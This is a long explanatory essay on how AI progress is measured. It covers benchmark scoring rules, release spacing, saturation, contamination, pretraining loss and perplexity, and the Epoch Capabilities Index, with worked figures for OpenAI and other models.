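- Partial credit is the share of checklist items that the answer meets, averaged over all questions.
- The complete-answer score is the share of questions on which the answer meets every item.

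Under the first rule, an answer that meets four of five items earns 0.8. Under the second it earns nothing.

Four OpenAI models spanning roughly two years took the test. The table compares the earliest with the latest and counts anything that did not earn credit as an error.

| Rule | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.4 | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 63.9% | 87.2% | 23.3 | 1.4 | 65% |
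| Complete answer | 13.2% | 47.6% | 34.4 | 3.6 | 40% |

The gain in complete answers is larger in points or as a ratio of scores, but the gain in partial credit is larger as a proportional reduction in errors. The error rate fell from 36.1% to 12.8% for partial credit and from 86.8% to 52.4% for complete answers. Using the same set of answers, someone who wants to report fast progress can say that GPT-5.4 is 3.6 times as good as GPT-4 Turbo at business analysis, based on complete answers, and someone who wants to report slow progress can say 1.4 times, based on partial credit.

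The two gains could even come from a single improvement. Suppose every checklist had five items and a model met each one independently. A model with a 63.9% chance of meeting each item would meet all five on 11% of questions (0.639⁵), and one with an 87.2% chance would do so on 50%. These figures are close to the actual 13.2% and 47.6%. Under these assumptions, the complete-answer score rises faster because it equals the chance of meeting one item, raised to the fifth power.

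The scoring rule also affects which type of question improved more. Under partial credit, scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 points on non-numerical ones. Under the complete-answer rule, the gains were 30.4 and 36.2 points, respectively.

The overall improvement is far too large to be chance. The 95% intervals for partial credit run from 62.0% to 65.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 85.8% to 88.7% for GPT-5.4. The automated grader is a bigger worry. On ten answers that three people also marked, its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.54. Replacing it with two other graders did not change the overall ranking of three leading models, although the graders agreed on the ranking for only 35% of individual questions. Banning tools treats all the models alike, but it may hide some of the progress in newer models, which developers train to use tools.

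### Why gain per release misleads

The results for all four models show how little the version names mean:

| Step | Gain in partial credit |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1 | 16.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 2.3 points |

The largest gain by far came between two models that both had a 4 in their names, and it was four times the gain from the move to a new whole-number version.

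A developer can release an improvement all at once or in pieces. If OpenAI had released only the first and last of these models, the same progress would have been a single gain of 23.3 points. If human level on this test were 95%, it would be 7.8 points above GPT-5.4. Dividing that gap by the latest gain of 2.3 points puts human level 3.4 releases away, while dividing it by the single gain of 23.3 points puts it a third of a release away. The two estimates differ only because of the release policy, since the models' abilities are the same in both cases.

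GPT releases now come much closer together. By Kaliaperumal's dates, GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, while GPT-5.6 came 11 weeks after GPT-5.5, so the earlier gap was about 13 times as long. The gain per release could therefore shrink to about a thirteenth even if progress per year stayed steady.

When a generation comes in several sizes, it is unclear which model counts as the successor. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 lists scores on 23 benchmarks for both GPT-5.5 and Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6. Kaliaperumal counts 9 wins and 14 losses for Luna, which costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5. Someone who treats Luna as the successor would conclude that the new generation mainly lowered the price.

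Measuring gain per year avoids most of these problems. Across the four business scores, the gain is about 12 points a year, regardless of how many models OpenAI released in that time. But the yearly rate still depends on the scoring rule and on how close scores already are to the test's maximum.

### Saturation

MMLU scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 to 86.4% for GPT-4. The exam's faulty questions cap legitimate scores at around 93.5%, so even a perfect successor to GPT-4 could have gained only about 7 points, a sixth of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Later gains therefore had to be small, however much the models' abilities improved. Lee reports that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise, and that companies have stopped publishing their MMLU results.

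The faulty questions also distort error rates. Based on raw scores, GPT-4.1, at 90.2%, made 28% fewer errors than GPT-4. But if neither model got credit on the faulty questions, errors on the sound ones fell by more than half, from about 7.1% of the test for GPT-4 to 3.3% for GPT-4.1.

Scores on a fixed test tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when the underlying progress is steady. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to results on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software problems, and found that the odds of success multiplied by about 5.8 each year. (Odds are successes divided by failures, so 80% means odds of 4.) At that rate, a score of 2% would become 11% after one year, 41% after two, 80% after three and 96% after four. The yearly gains of 9, 30, 39 and 16 points would look like a breakthrough followed by a slowdown, even though the odds grew at a constant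 rate.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. This was an enormous improvement, but the budget increased and questions were corrected during the same period, so the 92.6-point gain is not a clean measurement of it.

Errors in the original problems could have made scores plateau, and without a review people might have mistaken that plateau for a limit of AI. Epoch AI's *The benchmark* estimated from second reviews that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems needed repair or removal. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, no model could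 have scored above 62% on that tier.

A slowdown near the top of a test's scale can have causes other than saturation. Patel and colleagues attribute the small gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to scores approaching the ceiling. That is plausible for the partial-credit score, but the complete-answer score had plenty of room to rise and gained only 1.1 points, reaching 47.6%. Either progress on this kind of work really slowed, or the checklists contain items a good answer can reasonably leave out.

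The usual remedy is a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems from the many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and a computer program checks the proofs. Astra, which had almost nothing left to solve in Tier 4, scored 3%. This test, too, will become less useful as solutions are published, because later models could learn them in training. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the problems now have solutions. As of late October 2026, the training data of every model it had tested ended before the first solution appeared.

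### Contamination and training toward the test

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers, so the model can score well by remembering them. It matters most to a comparison between generations when it helps the newer model more than the older one. If it helps both equally, both scores rise, but the gain between them may barely change.

One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could see with its scores on questions the developer could not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, including 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what memorization would produce. On the easier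 tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are some evidence against a large contamination effect, but the held-out groups had only 20 and 53 problems, so contamination could have raised scores by several points without being detected.

Another way is to write new questions of the same type. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had read about the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The gain between the two models was 33.5 points on the new version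 and 21.5 on the original, partly because Astra already had the maximum score on the original.

Patel and colleagues searched several large public collections of training text and found no copies of their cases, though they could not check the AI companies' private data. They also compared scores on cases about real firms, which the models may have read about in training, with scores on cases about fictional ones. In finance, three leading models averaged 85.9% on questions about real firms and 70.9% on questions about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had probably read about the real firms in public filings and the press. The 15-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect because the two groups contain different questions. Most other fields showed no such advantage. Across the whole benchmark, scores from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 rose by 23.4 points on real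 cases and 23.0 on fictional ones, so familiarity with real firms explains almost none of the gain between generations.

Developers can also train a model for a test by using similar tasks instead of the test's own questions. The resulting skill is real but may be narrow. Claude Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, a separate set of puzzles, it scored 43.4, which Kaliaperumal describes as a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. He considers this consistent with training on similar games. A second test of the same skill, written by someone else and released after the model, is a good check on any large gain.

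### Ranking models on one skill

Changing a test affects the size of the gaps between models much more than it affects their order. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings stayed similar. On the business cases, both scoring rules put the four OpenAI models in the same order, although they give different sizes for the gains. Some neighboring models score too close together to be ranked separately. Claude Fable 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.0% and 88.4%, with overlapping error bars.

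Model rankings can depend on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Combining many tests into one score gives a single ranking, but someone has to decide how much each skill counts. The business benchmark supports only the claim that GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 Turbo at analyzing a written case in a single answer. Tests drawn from paid work are needed to show whether it is also better at a job that requires gathering facts and negotiating with colleagues.

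## Measuring progress by how well models predict text

A benchmark needs questions, an answer key and a scoring rule, and each of these can distort the gain between generations. AI developers can also compare models without any of them by measuring a pretrained model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of a text it has not seen before. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own loss curve in December.

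### Loss and perplexity

Suppose a text begins "She made him a" and continues "cup of tea". The model assigns a probability to each of the last three words based on the words before it. The surprise at a word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Surprise |
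|---|---|---|
| cup | 20% | 1.609 |
| of | 90% | 0.105 |
| tea | 50% | 0.693 |

The loss L is the average surprise over the n words of the text:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, given all the preceding text. The three surprises add up to 2.408, so the loss is 0.80. Perplexity is e^L, or 2.23. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 2.23 equally likely words. A better model that gave "tea" 80% and the same probabilities as before to the other two words would have a loss of 0.65 and a perplexity of 1.91.

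The Chinese article *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (DoNews, 2026) traces perplexity to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM. At the time, speech researchers judged how hard a recognition task was by the size of its vocabulary. Jelinek's group pointed out that a thousand words are much easier to recognize if some of them nearly always follow certain others.

L is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Some writers use base-2 logarithms, which make the same loss about 1.44 times as large, so you need to know the base to convert a loss to a perplexity. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka confirms that OpenAI's chart uses the natural logarithm and explains that the average is over tokens, not whole words (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

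### Why prediction is a form of compression

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this simple number tracks something fundamental. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He treats a compressor and a predictor as equivalent, which follows from a theorem the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948.

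A compressor shortens a text by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. The best possible code for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. "Tea", at 50%, takes 1 bit, and "cup", at 20%, takes 2.3. The whole phrase "cup of tea" takes about 3.5 bits, while its ten characters normally take 80. A receiver with the same model can recover the words from the code by running the model to get the same probabilities. A model that predicts better produces smaller files. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens take up about 179 kilobytes, and at 0.76 they take up about 137 (not counting the model itself, which the sender and receiver both need).

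The link from compression to intelligence is less certain. DoNews repeats an example from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that a reader must understand a detective novel to guess the murderer's name on the last page. The article also gives an example from astronomy, in which Tycho Brahe spent more than twenty years recording the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws, and Isaac Newton's theory of gravity then unified the laws. Each step described the same data more briefly and required more insight.

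Few words in a text are like the murderer's name, however. Most are easy to predict, and some are impossible, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable. The loss averages over all of them. Suppose that only one token in a thousand depends on real understanding, and that a new model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 10% to 90%. Its loss falls by ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002. A model that only got slightly better at predicting punctuation could reduce its loss by more.

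Small differences in loss can still be important because they accumulate over a long text. For example, a loss of 0.76 per token is 0.23 lower than a loss of 0.99. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the correct text a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high (e²³⁰).

### Why different companies' figures are not comparable

A loss figure depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second tokenizer cuts "cup" into two pieces, and the model still gives the whole phrase the same probability. The total surprise stays at 2.408, but dividing it by four tokens lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the model predicts the phrase equally well. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* notes that a model working letter by letter can have a much lower perplexity than one working word by word without being better. It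 adds that comparing two perplexities also requires knowing how the text was cleaned and how much earlier text each model can see.

A fairly easy way to solve the tokenizer problem is to divide the total surprise by the length of the text in characters or bytes. "Cup of tea" then comes to 0.35 bits per character however a tokenizer splits it. Taylor and McCoy propose a different correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. After they applied it, Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models that use far fewer of their weights for each token.

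Choosing the text is a harder problem. Legal contracts are easier to predict than poetry, and a model trained mostly on code will predict code well. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023), with colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, built a test called Paloma that measures how well models predict text from 546 domains of English and code, because a result on one body of text may not carry over to others.

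OpenAI measures its loss on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. Anthropic does the same with its own code. Keeping the sample private prevents models from memorizing it, but outsiders can't check the result. One company, Microsoft, has made a direct comparison. According to DoNews, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced the day after OpenAI's publication that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's sample. This was possible because the two companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI had given Microsoft access to the data. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested bits per byte for future comparisons between companies.

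### OpenAI's figures

DoNews gives the losses of several OpenAI models, and converting them to perplexity shows how narrow the range is:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Models that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

A model at GPT-3.5's level is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for a model at 0.76. OpenAI had been testing its models on open math problems for more than a year, and breakthroughs began with models at about 0.76. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, one of which proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

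Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and thinks that nobody may be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. This seriously limits how well loss can measure progress. People learned that a loss of 0.76 corresponds to solving open problems only by observing what models at that loss could do, and they could not have inferred it from the number in advance.

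Loss has the properties that MMLU percentages lack. It has a true zero, which a model would reach if it predicted every token correctly and with certainty, although no model could do this on real text. A fall of 0.1 also saves the same number of bits anywhere on the scale. But loss only measures how well a model predicts text. DoNews reports that the loss fell by only 0.025 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 it fell by about 0.08, more than three times as much. Hardly anyone who used the models would say that OpenAI made three times as much progress in the few months before GPT-4 as in the 33 months after it. On the business-school cases, GPT-5 scored 21 percentage points above GPT-4 Turbo, although loss barely fell over that whole period.

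In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the flat stretch that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Raschka nonetheless finds it fascinating how well the loss correlates with perceived performance.

### The sudden fall in 2026

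After the flat years, the loss dropped quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, analyzed the 13 models on OpenAI's chart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted one straight line to the period up to February 2026 and another to the months since. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast.

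The ratio is uncertain. METR puts it between about four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting point, because most of the fall in loss before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the earlier period began with GPT-4 instead, the loss would have fallen by only about 0.009 a year, and the recent rate would be about 17 times as high.

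Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 5% fewer tokens for this code, a model with a loss of 0.86 on the old scale would appear at about 0.905. That difference of 0.045 is larger than the 0.025 of progress the chart shows between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The chart would then understate progress during the flat years, but this would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

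Another possible artefact comes from using code as the test text. If OpenAI put more code into its recent training data, the models would predict code better without improving as much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, then at the AI safety research group Aether, tested this idea on models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov calculated their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes the objection less likely to matter, although the test didn't cover OpenAI's own models or its private code.

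If the fall is real, it could have several causes. Pachocki attributes it mainly to long-term research and computing power. He gives automation a smaller role, though he says AI contributed substantively to the design of the newest models. How much such contributions could speed up later progress matters mostly for projections.

gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost exactly where METR's two lines meet. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used computing power it could not exploit before. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes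 METR for leaving it out.

Anthropic's curve gives gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference is because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had kept improving would have less to catch up on. But catching up can't fully explain the faster progress if Anthropic's progress really did speed up too.

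The two explanations imply very different rates of future progress. If the rate of 0.156 a year continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide. DoNews reports falls of 0.025 in the slow period and 0.110 in the fast one, a total of 0.135 over about 44 months, or 0.037 a year. At that rate, the same fall would take about 20 months. The losses of OpenAI's next few base models should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

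Broader measures of capability do not show a similar break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and METR's index, the MCI, both continued along their earlier trends when the loss began to fall faster. In a research note of December 5, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason. Models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Improvements in this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. If such improvements drove progress in the years when the loss was flat, and pretraining became the main driver in 2026, overall capability could have kept rising steadily.

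This idea requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. That would be a strange coincidence unless the two were connected, but they could be, because computing power and researchers assigned to one kind of training are not available for the other. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that receives less review than its reports.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

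Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered OpenAI in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Research he led in 2020 showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as a model's size, data and computing power increase. A developer can therefore train several small models, extend the curve and estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. If the large model's loss is then higher than estimated, something has probably gone wrong in training.

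Kaplan doubts that loss would work as a limit. Pachocki had proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

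The first objection matters most for measuring progress, and Kaplan supports it with pairs of models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and the reasoning model o1:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's internal capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |

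The whole 15.5-point difference arose after pretraining, so someone who had only the loss figures would have concluded that o1 was no advance.

Loss also ranks other OpenAI models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, while o3, which came out two months later, has a loss of 0.902. That would make o3 the weaker model, but DoNews notes that it scored higher on many benchmarks. Pachocki accepts that reasoning before answering greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. So although loss measures prediction on a scale with equal steps, it cannot reliably rank finished models by capability. It works best for comparing base models, or finished models that had similar post-training.

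Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, and fitted a formula of this kind:

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The number c is the yearly rise in ECI among models with the same loss, so it estimates progress from everything except better text prediction. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

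The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI. Of Ivanov's checks, restricting the data to models from a single company changed the estimate the most, but the estimate stayed within the margin of error. However, 19 models is a small sample, and the release date stands for everything that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Developers of open-weight models can also train on answers from stronger closed models, which could raise their models' scores without much effect on the base model's loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

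Kaplan concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect might be smaller, because his estimate covers a period when companies were free to improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If they could no longer improve pretraining, he expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path".

The objection about gaming follows from the formula for loss. Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so a single Z makes its loss infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. A company that wanted to keep its model's loss above a limit might find subtler ways to make the model's predictions look bad. This is less of a worry in ordinary comparisons between generations, since a developer that wants to show progress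 has no reason to make the loss worse.

### Where people fall on the scale

OpenAI's figures include no human score, and measuring one is difficult because people do not assign a probability to every possible next word as they read.

In 1951, Shannon estimated how predictable English is by showing people a passage and asking them to guess the next letter until they got it right. He calculated from the number of guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter for someone who knows the preceding 100 letters. At an average of 4.5 characters per token, this corresponds to a perplexity between about 7 and 60 per token. The range is wide because small differences per letter compound over a whole token.

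Shannon used people to estimate how predictable English is for an ideal predictor, so his result is not quite a human score, but it allows a rough comparison. Chinchilla, a model DeepMind built in 2022, needed 0.667 bits per byte on a collection of web pages. A byte is usually one character in English, so this is close to the low end of Shannon's range. However, the texts were different, and Shannon's alphabet had no capital letters or punctuation.

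In 2022 researchers compared people with models in two experiments. In the first, 60 people read passages from the web and guessed the next token. They made about 18,500 guesses and were right 29% of the time. In the second, people saw two possible next tokens and judged how likely each was to be the correct one. The researchers used these judgments to estimate a human perplexity. People did worse in both experiments than even the smallest version of GPT-3.

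The second result is weaker because perplexity heavily penalizes badly judged probabilities. If a person gives a token a 1% chance and it appears, the surprise is 4.6. If they gave it a 0.01% chance, the surprise is 9.2. Few people can tell such small chances apart, so human perplexity partly measures skill at stating probabilities. One of the researchers later acknowledged limitations in the method, which probably explain why the estimate differs from Shannon's. The first experiment avoids this problem because participants only had to name the most likely token.

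Two other human figures are even less reliable. One, a perplexity of 12 on a collection of news sentences, was extrapolated rather than measured. Researchers fitted a curve to the perplexities and human quality ratings of language models from before 2017, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to the rating for human writing. The other figure is for LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. OpenAI gave a human perplexity of about 1 to 2, against 3.0 for GPT-3, but cited no source. The test's words were deliberately chosen so that people could guess them from the whole passage, so a human advantage there is little evidence of one on ordinary text.

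The direct experiments suggest that models passed people at predicting ordinary text by 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. Its smallest version could barely hold a conversation. If human level meant the human score on this scale, models would have been above it for years, although they still had a great deal to learn about reasoning, programming and almost any paid job.

The result is less surprising given what the task rewards. A model has read far more text than any person could. It can remember rare names and stock phrases, and pick up a writer's vocabulary and punctuation habits from a few paragraphs. People rarely need to do this because they read to find out what a writer means, and someone who fully understands an argument may still not know which of five synonyms comes next.

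One could instead define human level indirectly, as the loss at which models match people on some other test, but that loss would change over time. It could also differ between models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904, so if only o1 passed the test, its result would put human level at 0.904, while GPT-4o's would put it at a lower loss. Ivanov estimates that models with the same loss gain about 7 ECI points a year, so as post-training improves, models can reach any fixed score at a higher loss. This approach would also require the other test, with all its questions about scoring and comparison groups.

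## Combining many tests into one capability score

Text-prediction loss doesn't measure what post-training adds, and a single benchmark covers a narrow skill and soon saturates. Combining many benchmarks could fix both problems. Averaging the percentages is simplest, but it only works if every model has taken every test. Otherwise an old model with 90% on easy tests ranks above a new one with 60% on hard tests. Developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones, so most of the needed scores don't exist.

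Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different papers, and they have a standard way to deal with it.

### Item response theory

Item response theory assumes that every person has an ability and every question, or item, has a difficulty, and that both are numbers on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

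This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S.

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Each extra unit of ability multiplies a student's odds of answering a question correctly by e, about 2.7. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has odds of 1 to 1, and a student one unit better has odds of about 2.7 to 1.

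Questions also differ in how sharply they separate people. Nearly everyone who knows the method solves a clear algebra problem, and nearly everyone else fails. On a vague reading question, strong readers sometimes answer wrong and weak ones sometimes guess right. Each question therefore has a second number, called its slope or discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. Test theorists also plot how precisely a question measures people at each level of ability, as the discussion of the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. The plot peaks at the question's difficulty, because answers reveal little far above that level, where nearly everyone succeeds, or far below it, where nearly everyone fails.

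### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI. They replaced the people with models and the single questions with whole benchmarks:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% has a capability about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. To go from any score to a capability, one turns the equation around:

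capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

If the slope were 2, the same two scores would put the models only 1.5 units apart. Epoch AI, which publishes the resulting index, gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and very different slopes. One is WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, and the other is ARC-AGI:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
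|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model whose index score rises from 145 to 150 gains 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. The index treats both as the same 5-point gain in capability, though a reader comparing only the percentages would think the model had improved far more on ARC-AGI.

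The difficulties and slopes have to be estimated from the same data as the capabilities. In an example where every slope is 1, model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark. Model B scores 73% on that benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Model C has taken only the hard one, and scores 88%. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, A's capability is −1 and B's is 1. Since B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, its difficulty must be 2, one unit above B's capability, which puts C at 4. C is therefore 5 units better than A, although the two never took the same test. This comparison depends on B, so if B's result on the hard benchmark were wrong, C's capability would be wrong too.

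The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer results. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then takes a few seconds to adjust them all together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on large values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, yet the capabilities of the best models rise roughly in a straight line over time.

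The equation does not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150:

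ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

One unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points, so GPT-4's score of 1.60 becomes 125. Epoch AI later put it at 126, using more data. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

With one number per model, the equation explains 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explain most of the variation. The first is general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strong coding with weak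 vision and mathematics.

### Gains between generations on the index

The index allows a comparison that single benchmarks can't provide, because few tests were hard enough for GPT-6 and easy enough for GPT-4. The figures combine Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 with its November score for GPT-6 Astra:

| Step | Gain in ECI points | Time between releases | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) to GPT-5 (150) | 24 | 29 months | 10 |
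| GPT-5 (150) to GPT-6 Astra (169) | 19 | 13 months | 18 |

The later step was smaller than the earlier one but much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 161, so more than half of the later step happened before the name changed.

These differences have wide margins of error. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could be from 20 to 29 points. Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores together as new results arrive. Astra's score was 166 at first and 169 by November. At the recent pace, 3 points is about two and a half months of progress.

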